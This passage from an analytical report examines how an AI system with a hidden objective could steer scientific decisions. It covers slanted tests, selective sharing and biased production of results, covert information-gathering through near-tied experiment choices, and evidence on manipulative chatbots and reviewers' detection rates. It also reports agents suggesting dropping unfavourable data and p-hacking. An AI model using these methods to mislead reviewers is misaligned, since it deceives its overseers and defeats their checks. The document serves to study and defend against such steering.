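The first line means that a pass on test 1 is at least as good evidence of safety as a pass on test 2, and the second means that a failure on test 1 is at least as good evidence of danger as a failure on test 2. The decisive test meets both conditions when compared with either assay. Neither assay meets both when compared with the other, because a pass is stronger evidence on the strict one and a failure is stronger evidence on the lenient one. To choose between them, reviewers would have to decide which mistake they most want to avoid. Steering is hardest to spot in choices like this, since there is often a reasonable case for either test.

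### When the better test costs more

The decisive test yields about 3.1 times as much information as the lenient assay, so the assay provides more information per euro if the decisive test costs more than 3.1 times as much. If the assay costs €1,000 and the decisive test costs €4,000, for example, the laboratory gets 0.28 bits per €1,000 from the assay and 0.22 from the decisive test. A system with no hidden objective might recommend the assay for that reason, so a reviewer can learn very little from the recommendation alone.

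How the proposal uses a pass is more revealing. The lenient assay is a good first screen because it safely eliminates 40 of every 100 compounds, and the laboratory could then run the decisive test on the remaining 60. At the prices above, this would cost €340,000 per 100 compounds, compared with €400,000 for running the decisive test on all of them, and the decisions would be just as good. Screening first saves money whenever the decisive test costs more than 2.5 times as much as the assay. A proposal to scale up on the strength of a pass alone is harder to defend, though a very tight budget might explain it.

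*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a real case in which a weak test prevailed partly because it cost less. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to judge drugs for irregular heartbeats. A group at Harvard checked whether patients survived. Others, including Joel Morganroth, checked whether the drugs made heartbeats more regular, on the theory that more regular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Checking heartbeats took days or weeks, while a survival study took years and cost far more.

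Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. A speaker there called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". A large randomised trial later showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

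Morganroth had favoured the quicker measure before working with the companies, and the survival studies really were expensive. Doctors came to rely on the wrong test without anyone needing to lie.

### Choosing among true results

Steering can also work across many experiments, by controlling which results people see. In December 1953, after research had linked smoking to cancer, US tobacco executives agreed to counter that research with other research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models two parts of this strategy.

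In the model, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B works perhaps 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that B is either a little better or a little worse than A. In each round, scientists who favour B try it on some patients, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs. Those who favour A use A, and learn about B only from colleagues who try it.

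Policy makers, who don't run experiments, start out sceptical of B. They learn from some of the scientists, but they also hear from a propagandist who wants them to keep preferring A.

One of the propagandist's methods, selective sharing, is to collect the scientists' honest results and pass on only those that happen to favour A. There are usually plenty of these. If each scientist tries B on ten patients and it works 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of the trials will have fewer than five successes, so twenty scientists trying B would produce about five misleading results per round. In many of the simulations, the scientists became nearly certain that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse.

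Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists, when B's advantage was larger and when each trial had more patients. With 1,000 patients per trial, fewer than one trial in a thousand would favour A by chance. Adding scientists often made policy makers do worse if each policy maker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist had more misleading results to share.

The other method is biased production, in which the propagandist runs trials of B using the same procedures as everyone else but publishes only the results that favour A. This works best when the trials are as small as possible. A single trial with 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B and be useless to the propagandist. But if the propagandist ran 1,000 trials with one patient each, B would fail in about 450, and the propagandist could publish only those.

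An AI system could share results selectively in a rationale's summary of earlier research. A system that runs many cheap simulations or small experiments and decides which to show people could use biased production. GPT-5 designed nearly 30,000 reaction mixtures at Ginkgo. A system doing similar work with a hidden objective would have plenty of true results to choose from if people read only its selection.

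The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model are easier to fool than the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's, who knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The policy makers don't allow for the filtering of the results they see, and they can count the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern remained.

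Selective reporting can distort beliefs even when nobody has a hidden objective. In another version of the model, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still move towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if they saw all the results. An AI system instructed to give a balanced summary could have the same effect, so a reviewer who finds a skewed selection of studies hasn't necessarily found hidden steering.

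### How funding shifts research questions

Industry funding provides the best real-world evidence that influence over research questions matters, because funders often decide what scientists study without altering the results. *The Science for Profit Model* describes companies paying for research that may be methodologically sound but whose focus guarantees them a "safe" outcome.

For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an analysis of projects sponsored by food companies, in which 40 per cent looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10 per cent at highly processed food. Lack of exercise is a real health problem, but people who hear four times as much about it as about processed food may well misjudge how much each contributes.

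The same review describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials. Most of the industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company or with a different dose of the same drug. There are often good reasons to use a placebo, but doctors also need to know whether a new drug is better than its competitors. The fertiliser trial described earlier had the same problem, because it left out the cheaper brand the farmer already used.

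Standards of proof can be slanted too. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares several studies by Meta and its academic collaborators. One study of Facebook's benefits for well-being counted a result as significant if its p-value (the chance of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect) was below 0.1. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election used stricter corrections for having tested many outcomes. One of them found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the researchers didn't count the result as significant.

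The problem is the lenient threshold in the well-being study, since correcting for many tests, as in the election studies, is good practice. Someone reading only one of these papers probably wouldn't notice the difference, so reviewers need to compare standards across a series of proposals as well as check each one.

Funding patterns alone can't show who influenced whom. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from leading journals and found that 49 per cent had at least one author with recent ties to a company that owns a social media platform. These ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. The same pattern would appear whether companies preferred studies that blame users or supported scientists who were already interested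 in those topics.

Researchers disagree about how much industry has skewed research agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some authors found no significant effect from commercialisation. It also criticises research on both sides for relying on surveys, interviews and case studies, which can miss influences that researchers don't notice. The evidence that research topics differ by sponsor seems stronger than the evidence about why they differ.

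Holman and Bruner tested whether selection alone could produce a bias. They simulated 20 researchers who wanted only the truth but measured success in slightly different ways. Industry funded those whose methods made its drug look good. These researchers then ran more trials and trained more newcomers, and the community became less likely to settle on the better treatment. Selection had no effect if everyone started with the same method. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* also warns that independent funding without restrictions can make the problem worse, since a funder that rewards productive researchers may reward those whom industry has already made productive.

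An AI system could do something similar without funding anybody. It could search the methods that scientists already accept for those that favour its objective, and propose them repeatedly. Each proposal would cite respectable precedents.

### Does this apply to AI?

An AI system can steer people as the prosecutor does only if it prefers one decision over another, has a good idea of what would persuade the reviewers, and controls which test they consider.

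The preference is the most uncertain part. *Bayesian Persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2022) started a forum discussion about applying the model to AI, in which Eric Neyman objected that people choose an AI system's reward and could penalise it for withholding information. Neyman thought that getting the system to tell the truth was a much bigger problem. The objection is fair if training produces the preferences people intend, but a hidden objective may be one nobody intended. Penalising a system for withholding what it knows also doesn't ensure that it proposes the best way to find out what nobody knows yet.

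There is evidence that even a mild preference can affect an AI system's research. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, such as being for or against immigration. They did not tell the agents which conclusion to reach. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results then diverged, and they often reported opposite conclusions.

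An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86 per cent of the reports. Three human experts assessed each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three approved 78 per cent of them. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so biased production no longer requires a tobacco company's budget. However, the researchers supplied the beliefs, and the agents chose how to analyse existing data, not which experiment to run.

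*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found a smaller effect with a more direct instruction. It told two agents to choose the defensible approach whose result best fitted a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent for one agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 per cent for the other, and both changes were within the margin of error. The instruction affected the first agent's verdicts more than its estimates. This suggests that reviewers should check both how the system obtained its numbers and whether its conclusion follows from them.

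A system can also adopt its user's preference. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that people testing product changes wanted positive results, and that in a number of sessions the AI agent helped by suggesting dubious techniques such as dropping data from unfavourable days. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that coding agents' p-values bunched just below 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance, mostly because the agents had searched through different specifications. How much they did this depended on the model and the context. These studies make it plausible that an AI system with an aim of its own could pursue it through ordinary research choices, though none of them shows a system doing so.

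A system with no preferences about people's decisions would have no reason to steer them. Bengio and colleagues intend their Scientist AI to have no such preferences, so whether the prosecutor's example applies to it depends on whether their training method works.

A system can often easily work out what would persuade reviewers. Regulators and funders publish many of their criteria, and a system with access to past approval decisions could infer the rest. If the threshold is uncertain, though, a pass on the lenient assay may not be enough to persuade them. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to the reviewers requiring a 50 or a 60 per cent chance of safety. The lenient assay would lead to scaling up only 30 per cent of the time, because a pass would fail to convince the stricter reviewers. An assay that passes two in seven unsafe compounds would satisfy both kinds of reviewer and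 lead to scaling up 50 per cent of the time. The system would therefore do better to propose the more informative assay, even though its only goal is to get the compound made.

Language models seem capable of this kind of strategy. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models write arguments about contested claims, choosing what information to reveal in order to change another model's opinion. Stronger models were more persuasive and adapted what they revealed more skilfully, and training made even a small model much better at the task. The study didn't test whether models could design experiments to persuade, or whether they could persuade people. The systems tested are now old, so current ones are probably more capable. A later section discusses how easily AI systems can manipulate people in practice.

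Laboratories differ most in who chooses the experiments. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, people decide what to test, and someone who knows the field can suggest a better experiment. AutoDNA's agents choose variations themselves after a person makes a general request. Most arrangements fall between these two, with people formally free to choose but in practice considering only what the system proposes.

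### How reviewers can respond

Reviewers can refuse to act without a more informative test. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if the receiver can commit to the sender's least-preferred action whenever any uncertainty remains, the sender has to reveal everything. In the laboratory example, the reviewers would announce that they won't scale anything up without a decisive test.

They have to be willing to follow the rule, which can mean giving up something useful. Suppose a compound passes a test that makes it 95 per cent likely to be safe, and no decisive test exists. A rule that requires complete certainty would still reject it. Requiring 90 per cent certainty is more practical and, as the judge's example showed, removes most of the advantage of a slanted test.

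Reviewers can also commission a separate test. This is especially effective against the lenient assay, because a pass leaves them exactly at their threshold, where even slightly unfavourable evidence would change their decision. Repeating the same assay can be enough if its mistakes are random. An unsafe compound then has only a 9 in 49 chance of passing twice, and a compound that does pass twice is 70 per cent likely to be safe. But if the assay misses a kind of danger, such as damage to an organ it doesn't examine, an unsafe compound will keep passing. The second test should therefore work differently, and preferably somebody other than the AI system should choose it.

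Reviewers can also discount results for selection, but this helps only if they don't already know how the selection worked. The judge already allows for the prosecutor's slanted investigation, so would gain nothing by discounting the evidence further. Weatherall and colleagues' policy makers would benefit from discounting, because they don't realise that someone has filtered the results. They would still have to decide how much to discount, and Weatherall and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasonable-looking rules for distrusting sources left a community permanently divided.

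Miao and colleagues propose estimating the discount by having AI agents carry out many plausible analyses of the same data. The m-value is the share of those analyses that would support a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. When they applied this method to the immigration data, 13.5 per cent of the human teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5 per cent of the range. This would be harder to do for experiments, because reviewers can't easily run every test a system might have proposed.

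Records of how the system made its choices are useful too. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) used a language model to look for cases in which AI scientist systems had tried several approaches and reported only the most favourable. Given only the finished paper, the model caught 32 per cent of these cases and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the others. Adding the logs and code raised these figures to 67 and 27 per cent. Reviewers have a similar reason to ask for the alternatives that a system rejected.

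The choice of test can also be evidence of what the proposer already knows. If a system has private reason to think a compound is unsafe, it may avoid a test that would show this. In Jiang's model, a sender chooses the test and a receiver acts on the result. When favourable evidence isn't too expensive to produce, senders with better private information choose more informative tests to set themselves apart, and the receiver can work out what they know. When favourable evidence is much more expensive than unfavourable evidence, senders with different information may all choose the same test. The receiver then learns nothing from the choice, and may get a less informative test than if the sender had no private information.

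## Can an experiment gather information for a purpose it does not state?

An experiment can serve a hidden objective by collecting information that the proposal never mentions, just as a slanted test can serve one by changing what people believe. A system looking for the answer to an unstated question might only have to pick, from several reasonable experiments, one that also answers that question.

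### One result, two questions

Statisticians also call expected information gain the mutual information between a question and a result. With Q for the question and R for the result, this gives another way to write the formula for the average reduction in uncertainty:

I(Q; R) = sum over all q and r of P(q, r) × log₂ [P(q, r) / (P(q) × P(r))]

P(q, r) is the probability that the answer is q and the result is r. If the result is independent of the answer, P(q, r) equals P(q) × P(r), every logarithm is zero, and the experiment yields no information about that question.

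*A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) traces the measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. Researchers usually apply the measure to the question they care about, but Q can be any question with an uncertain answer, including one the proposal does not state.

Suppose a workshop wants to know whether drying a wood glue for longer makes it stronger, and considers both answers equally likely. An AI system could propose either of these trials:

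- **One-supplier trial:** the staff glue 40 joints, all with hardener from the same supplier.
- **Two-supplier trial:** the staff glue 40 joints, half of them with hardener from a second supplier.

The one-supplier trial gives the right answer about drying time 89 per cent of the time, so its information gain is:

0.89 × log₂(0.89 / 0.5) + 0.11 × log₂(0.11 / 0.5) ≈ 0.50 bits

Mixing suppliers adds a little variation, so the two-supplier trial is right only 88.7 per cent of the time and yields 0.49 bits. But it also shows which supplier sells the purer hardener, because purer hardener makes stronger joints. If the workshop had no idea which supplier was better, this adds another full bit.

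| Trial | Bits about drying time | Bits about the suppliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two suppliers | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.49 |

A reviewer who checks only the stated question sees two almost identical trials and can't tell why the system chose the one with two suppliers. It may have done so to check that the answer holds for more than one brand of hardener, which is good practice. Or the system's developer may also sell purchasing advice and have built it to find out which suppliers to recommend. The procedure and measurements would be the same in both cases.

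A system might also choose the two-supplier trial simply because it counts all the information. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that scores experiments by how much they reveal about two things together: which family of models fits the data, and what values that model's parameters have. With S for a second question, the total splits like this:

I(R; Q, S) = I(R; Q) + I(R; S | Q)

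The last term is the information about S that remains to be gained once the answer to Q is known. A system that scored the glue trials this way would prefer the two-supplier trial, at 1.49 bits to 0.50, even if it had no hidden purpose. So the reviewer needs to know which questions the score covers.

Information gathered beyond an experiment's stated purpose can serve a hidden objective only if it reaches the system or somebody acting for the system. In AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory, results go straight back to the agents that plan the next run. The workshop could hide who sells each hardener from its system by labelling the bottles A and B and keeping the key. The system would still learn that one hardener is better, and the answer about drying time would be just as good.

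### Room for preference among near-ties

If N experiments answer the stated question about equally well, the choice among them can reflect up to log₂ N bits of preference, which is one bit for two experiments and three bits for eight.

Choosing one of eight candidate trials is a three-bit choice. Suppose a system favours trials that compare suppliers, use a particular instrument and finish by Friday. If half of all candidates have each feature, and the features are unrelated, one in eight has all three. A set of eight will therefore contain about one such trial on average, and the system can choose it and still answer the stated question almost as well. Over 20 rounds, these choices total 60 bits.

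Requiring the highest-scoring experiment would help only if someone could score experiments precisely enough to distinguish 89 per cent accuracy from 88.7. Doing so with reasonable confidence would take about 90,000 simulated runs of each glue trial. The simulation would also depend on assumptions about glue that are probably too inaccurate to detect such a small difference.

Sensible-looking scoring rules can also disagree. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) compares a simple rule, which picks the experiment on which the candidate models disagree most, with rules that concentrate on whatever remains unresolved. When the simulated system had two unknown mechanisms, the rules did equally well in all 144 trials. With eight mechanisms, the most refined rule found the best experiment 65 per cent of the time and the simple one 2 per cent. The paper also proves that, as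 the number of mechanisms grows, the probability that the simple rule and a basic version of the alternative choose different experiments approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, that limit is 95 per cent. A system could therefore often defend an experiment it chose for other reasons by citing a rule that happened to favour it.

A single choice reveals very little about an unstated purpose, but a series of choices can reveal more. Suppose that each round offers two equally good trials, only one of which compares suppliers. A neutral system would choose the comparison about half the time, and would choose it ten times out of ten in only one series in 1,024. A weaker preference takes more rounds to detect. A neutral system has a 17 per cent chance of choosing the comparison at least seven times out of ten, but only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of choosing it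 at least 70 times out of 100. Someone who reviews one proposal at a time would miss even a preference that appeared in every round.

A clear pattern shows that the choices weren't neutral, but it doesn't show why. The system may compare suppliers every time because a user once told it to make results more robust. People who look for enough patterns will also find some by chance. If they checked 1,000 unrelated features, each present in half the candidates, they should expect about one to turn up ten times out of ten.

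### What a reviewer would need

For that reason, reviewers should list the unstated questions worth checking before they look at the proposals. With 20 unrelated questions on the list, the chance that at least one shows a ten-out-of-ten pattern by accident is about 2 per cent.

Reviewers can start by asking who might want to know something that the laboratory hasn't asked. The information could concern suppliers, competitors or the staff's routines. Some of the most important questions may be about the review itself. For example, a trial with one slightly odd step would show whether anybody reads the procedure carefully.

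*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that mutual information is symmetric. A result therefore carries information about a question exactly when knowing the answer would help to predict the result. As an easy first check for each question, the reviewer can ask whether a different answer would change the measurements they expect. In the two-supplier trial, they would expect supplier A's joints to be stronger if A's hardener were purer, so the trial must reveal something about the suppliers.

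The reviewer needs an independent estimate of how much information the experiment would provide about the stated question and about those on the list. Existing methods can provide this. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) explains that researchers can calculate the information gain for almost any quantity. Their models often include "nuisance parameters", which affect the result but aren't what they want to learn about. The purity of the hardener would normally be one of these, and the reviewer could run the same calculation with purity as the target. Shah and Kartik give a formula for the gain that avoids slow simulations when effects are roughly linear and the noise follows a bell curve.

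The estimate should come from people or software independent of the system that proposed the experiment, since a system with a hidden objective could overstate the gain from an experiment it favours. The estimate also depends on which theories the model includes, and can be badly wrong if the correct theory isn't among them. Shah and Kartik's software checks for this by flagging cases where no available theory fits the data well. When they tried it on 40 claims from the A-Lab in Berkeley, it flagged all four that a later analysis found inconclusive, and wrongly flagged four of the 36 that the analysis confirmed. Four inconclusive claims are too few to establish a reliable detection rate, but the check takes few resources and seems worth having.

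None of this helps with a question that nobody thought to list. A system that has more knowledge than its reviewers might propose an experiment to get an answer whose value they don't recognise. This is a good reason to want a system with no hidden objective.

### The case that a Scientist AI has no hidden purpose

In their 2025 plan for a Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues want every query to have exactly one correct probability. If several answers were equally correct, the system could choose the one that served a goal and still be correct. Several answers can be correct when a query assumes something impossible, because probability theory then allows any answer. They therefore want to ensure that queries don't contradict themselves or the data.

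The system would also keep no memory between queries and would give the same answer to the same query. That would make it hard to spread a search for supplier information over ten experiments and stop when it had enough. It wouldn't prevent a constant bias, because a system can always lean towards comparing suppliers without any memory. Information about earlier experiments can also reach the system through the data, since the research loop adds each result before the next proposal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into its next query could turn it into an agent.

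A theory containing a hidden goal would also start out less likely, because the system halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit of length. Ten bits of instructions for pursuing a goal would make a theory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less likely. To make up for this, it would have to explain the data 1,024 times better than the same theory without the goal. Bengio and colleagues expect it to do worse, because planning uses computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions, and they think an elaborate goal would take far more than ten bits. However, the penalty applies to the system's theories about the world, and the neural network that estimates their probabilities could have a bias that isn't written into any theory.

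Finally, the system samples experiments instead of always proposing the top scorer. Suppose the probability of proposing an experiment is proportional to its information gain, the score counts only drying time, and the two glue trials are the only candidates. The system would then propose the one-supplier trial 50.5 per cent of the time and the two-supplier trial 49.5 per cent. A biased score could raise the two-supplier trial to 90 per cent only by making its estimated gain nine times the other's, which an independent estimate would easily expose. A system that always chose the top scorer would be much easier to bias, because an error of just over 0.01 bits would switch its choice to the two-supplier trial.

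Bengio and colleagues also worry that the system might tamper with the sources of its information gain. A system meant to reduce uncertainty about tomorrow's room temperature, for example, might propose locking the thermostat at 20 degrees instead of studying how the room warms up. They suggest excluding such tampering from the scope of an experiment and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is modelling. A reviewer could probably spot the thermostat proposal, but subtler cases would be difficult to spot because most experiments have to change something to measure it.

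### Training that ignores a prediction's effects

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a more formal version of the argument. It focuses on the Predictor, the part of the system that estimates probabilities. The Predictor's training data separate established facts from records of what people said, so that it learns to explain people's goals rather than imitate them.

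The central rule is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup, then makes the prediction come true by throwing the game. The Predictor's training score depends only on a fixed set of past data, so influencing the future can't improve it. Developers also mustn't train several versions and keep whichever one forecasts best after release. The Predictor can still answer questions about the effects of its own predictions, as it would any other question.

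The formal condition is roughly that if two futures are equally likely beforehand, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the Predictor's forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor that treats left and right alike can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. But it could steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

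A preference for information might go undetected in the same way. Swapping the names of the two hardener suppliers would expose a system that wanted supplier A to do well, but not one that wanted to find out which supplier was better, because that system would behave the same way after the swap. The rule against rewarding effects would still apply to it.

The argument then turns to probability. An untrained network is very unlikely to have a coherent harmful goal, and nothing in the training is meant to push it towards one. Bengio and colleagues express this as a limit:

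probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. Among untrained networks with similar training scores, some share will be dangerous, and R is the largest such share at any score. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for instance, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

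Nobody can compute either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 100 errors for each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration and don't assume independence in the proof. Without independence, the share could be much larger, because a single bias could cause all 10,000 errors at once.

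The argument assumes that the data and the system's initial beliefs are neutral, and that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor were perfectly trained. It does not cover honest mistakes, human misuse, malicious queries, deliberately skewed data, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of any agent built around a Predictor.

This argument applies less well to gathering information for an unstated purpose. The limit covers harms that the designers have specified, and finding out who sells purer hardener is unlikely to be one of them. The argument also assumes that harm requires many coordinated errors, but one well-chosen experiment might be enough to obtain valuable information, so the argument is stronger for a long campaign than for one convenient choice.

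### Objections and replies

Real training only approximates the ideal, so a network might develop a goal that shows up only in occasional errors. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation introduces errors but doesn't reward steering. They add that the guardrail can allow wider safety margins when the Predictor is uncertain, and that with enough computing power the Predictor would approach the ideal. This is fairly reassuring about large errors, but less so about experiments with nearly equal scores. If the system always picks the top scorer, a very small but consistent error could decide which of them goes ahead.

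The network could also contain knowledge that its outputs never express. According to a summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The July paper relies partly on the system's explanations to limit this problem, but acknowledges that they don't solve it completely.

The experiment generator seems a bigger weakness, because it is a separate network in the 2025 plan and the July proof covers only the Predictor. The generator learns from simulated results, so it wouldn't receive rewards for real-world effects either. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't seek new experiments at all. If two theories fit the data equally well, it only averages their predictions. To propose experiments, it would need an added component that looks for them.

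Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a component that generates ideas doesn't have to be neutral as long as a neutral estimator checks them. This should work well against false claims. If a generator reported 0.49 bits for an experiment that yielded only 0.10, the estimator would detect the error. But the two-supplier trial does yield 0.49 bits about drying time, so the estimator would confirm that figure, and it would calculate the extra bit about the suppliers only if somebody asked for it.

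Self-fulfilling predictions raise another problem. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. If the system answers 10 per cent, investors hold back and the chance really is 10 per cent, but if it answers 90 per cent, they fund the startup and that answer is also correct. A system that can choose between two correct answers can influence whether the startup succeeds without making an error. Something similar could happen in a laboratory if a confident forecast led people to give an experiment their best staff and equipment.

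The proposed solution is to ask the Predictor what would happen if it gave each possible answer, without rewarding it for favoring any of them. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate predictions for these hypothetical cases is still an open problem. The software around the Predictor would then choose among the consistent answers. Bengio and colleagues require this software to follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the answer with the lowest predicted harm.

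Heitzig proposes removing the system's choice of answer by having it report a set of probabilities determined in advance by a mathematical rule. Suppose the startup would have a 40 per cent chance if the system gave no answer. One version of the rule then produces values between 10 and 40 per cent, with some gaps, and a more even-handed version produces the whole range from 10 to 90 per cent. A range that wide wouldn't help the founder much.

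Fornasiere and colleagues suggest breaking ties between predictions without considering the consequences. A laboratory could likewise choose at random among all experiments within, say, 0.05 bits of the best. This would remove the log₂ N bits of room for preference among the listed candidates, though whoever draws up the list could still leave some out. The laboratory would also occasionally run a slightly worse experiment, which seems a small drawback.

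### What is left for the reviewer

If the argument is correct, reviewers can use the Predictor to check proposals without worrying that it has a purpose of its own. If they ask how much the two-supplier trial would reveal about the suppliers, its answer should be one bit. Reviewers still have to think of the question and decide whether the laboratory wants to collect that information and who should receive it.

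Reviewers also have to consider whether a user could have phrased the stated question, or a developer could have built the experiment generator, so that the experiments also answer a different question. An honest Predictor wouldn't prevent this, and it might not report it unless asked.

If the argument fails, a biased Predictor used to check proposals might approve the same experiments its bias led it to favour. Reviewers would need estimates from a separately developed system, a record of the near-ties in each round, and enough rounds to show a pattern. They would probably still miss a weak preference, or one that a single experiment could satisfy.

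Reviewers of today's AI-proposed experiments are in this second position because the systems that propose them aren't Scientist AIs, which LawZero is still building. Developers commonly train language models by rewarding responses that people rate highly, and Bengio and colleagues want to rule out this kind of reward.

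## How often do people notice a hidden aim when one is present?

No published study seems to have given scientists a set of experiment proposals, some with a hidden aim, and counted how many of those they caught. The nearest evidence comes from people who took advice or chose books with the help of chatbots that were secretly steering them, and from scientists who reviewed papers containing planted errors. Most of these people missed most of the steering or errors, although a scientist reading a proposal would have some advantages that the people choosing books lacked.

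### Advice from an agent with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people. Each person worked through three imaginary decisions, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as handling a conflict with a close friend). Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

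The agent ran on GPT-4o and came in three versions. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had the hidden goal of moving the person towards one harmful option. The third had the same goal, plus a list of psychological tactics such as flattery and false urgency.

| Agent | Financial decisions that shifted to a harmful option | People who mentioned a hidden motive | Emotional decisions that shifted to a harmful option | People who mentioned a hidden motive |
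|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 2.6% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 13.2% | 42.3% | 8.1% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% | 41.5% | 9.8% |

The table uses the paper's detailed results. The abstract gives different values for the first two financial figures, 35.8 and 62.3 per cent.

About 23 of the 154 people (15 per cent) who talked to a manipulative agent mentioned a hidden motive, compared with one of the 79 who talked to the neutral agent. The true share who noticed is probably higher, because Sabour and colleagues never asked about hidden motives and counted only people who brought them up in written feedback. Still, more than three-quarters of the people in every group called their agent helpful.

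The list of tactics made almost no difference to what people chose. It may have made the agent easier to notice in financial decisions, but the groups were too small to be sure.

People could avoid the harm without detecting the agent's goal, because the bad financial options had visible drawbacks, such as a price above the budget, a subscription fee or very few reviews. A scientist reviewing an experiment would know more about their field than most people know about fitness trackers, and would have a real stake in the decision. But a slanted experiment might not have such visible drawbacks.

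Pointing out an agent's hidden goal during the conversation seems to greatly reduce the agent's influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an agent that was secretly pushing a harmful belief. About half of them saw notes that highlighted manipulative phrases and named the tactic and the aim behind it. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the agent's goal than those of people who saw no notes.

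The notes were possible only because the software could read the agent's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task hardly agreed with them. So even people who knew what to look for often disagreed about whether it was there, much as the experts in the iGEM study did about dual-use risk.

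### Sponsored books

Choosing a book is closer to choosing an experiment, because the person asks for suggestions and the AI system selects and describes them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a title from a large catalogue. The software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running one of five leading models of the time.

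| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

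The detection score is an average across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they reported no bias.

Most people scored zero because they didn't suspect anything. Only 22.3 per cent reported bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6 per cent did when it also tried to hide the persuasion. Those who did suspect something usually named the right books.

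The 14.6 per cent overstates how often people noticed the covert persuasion. The published figures imply that roughly 10 per cent of people also reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally and merely listed the sponsored ones first. People were therefore only about one and a half times as likely to report bias when the chatbot was covertly persuading them.

Hiding the persuasion cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2 to 40.7 per cent, which is still about twice what random choice would produce. A system that has to get past a suspicious reviewer may likewise have less influence.

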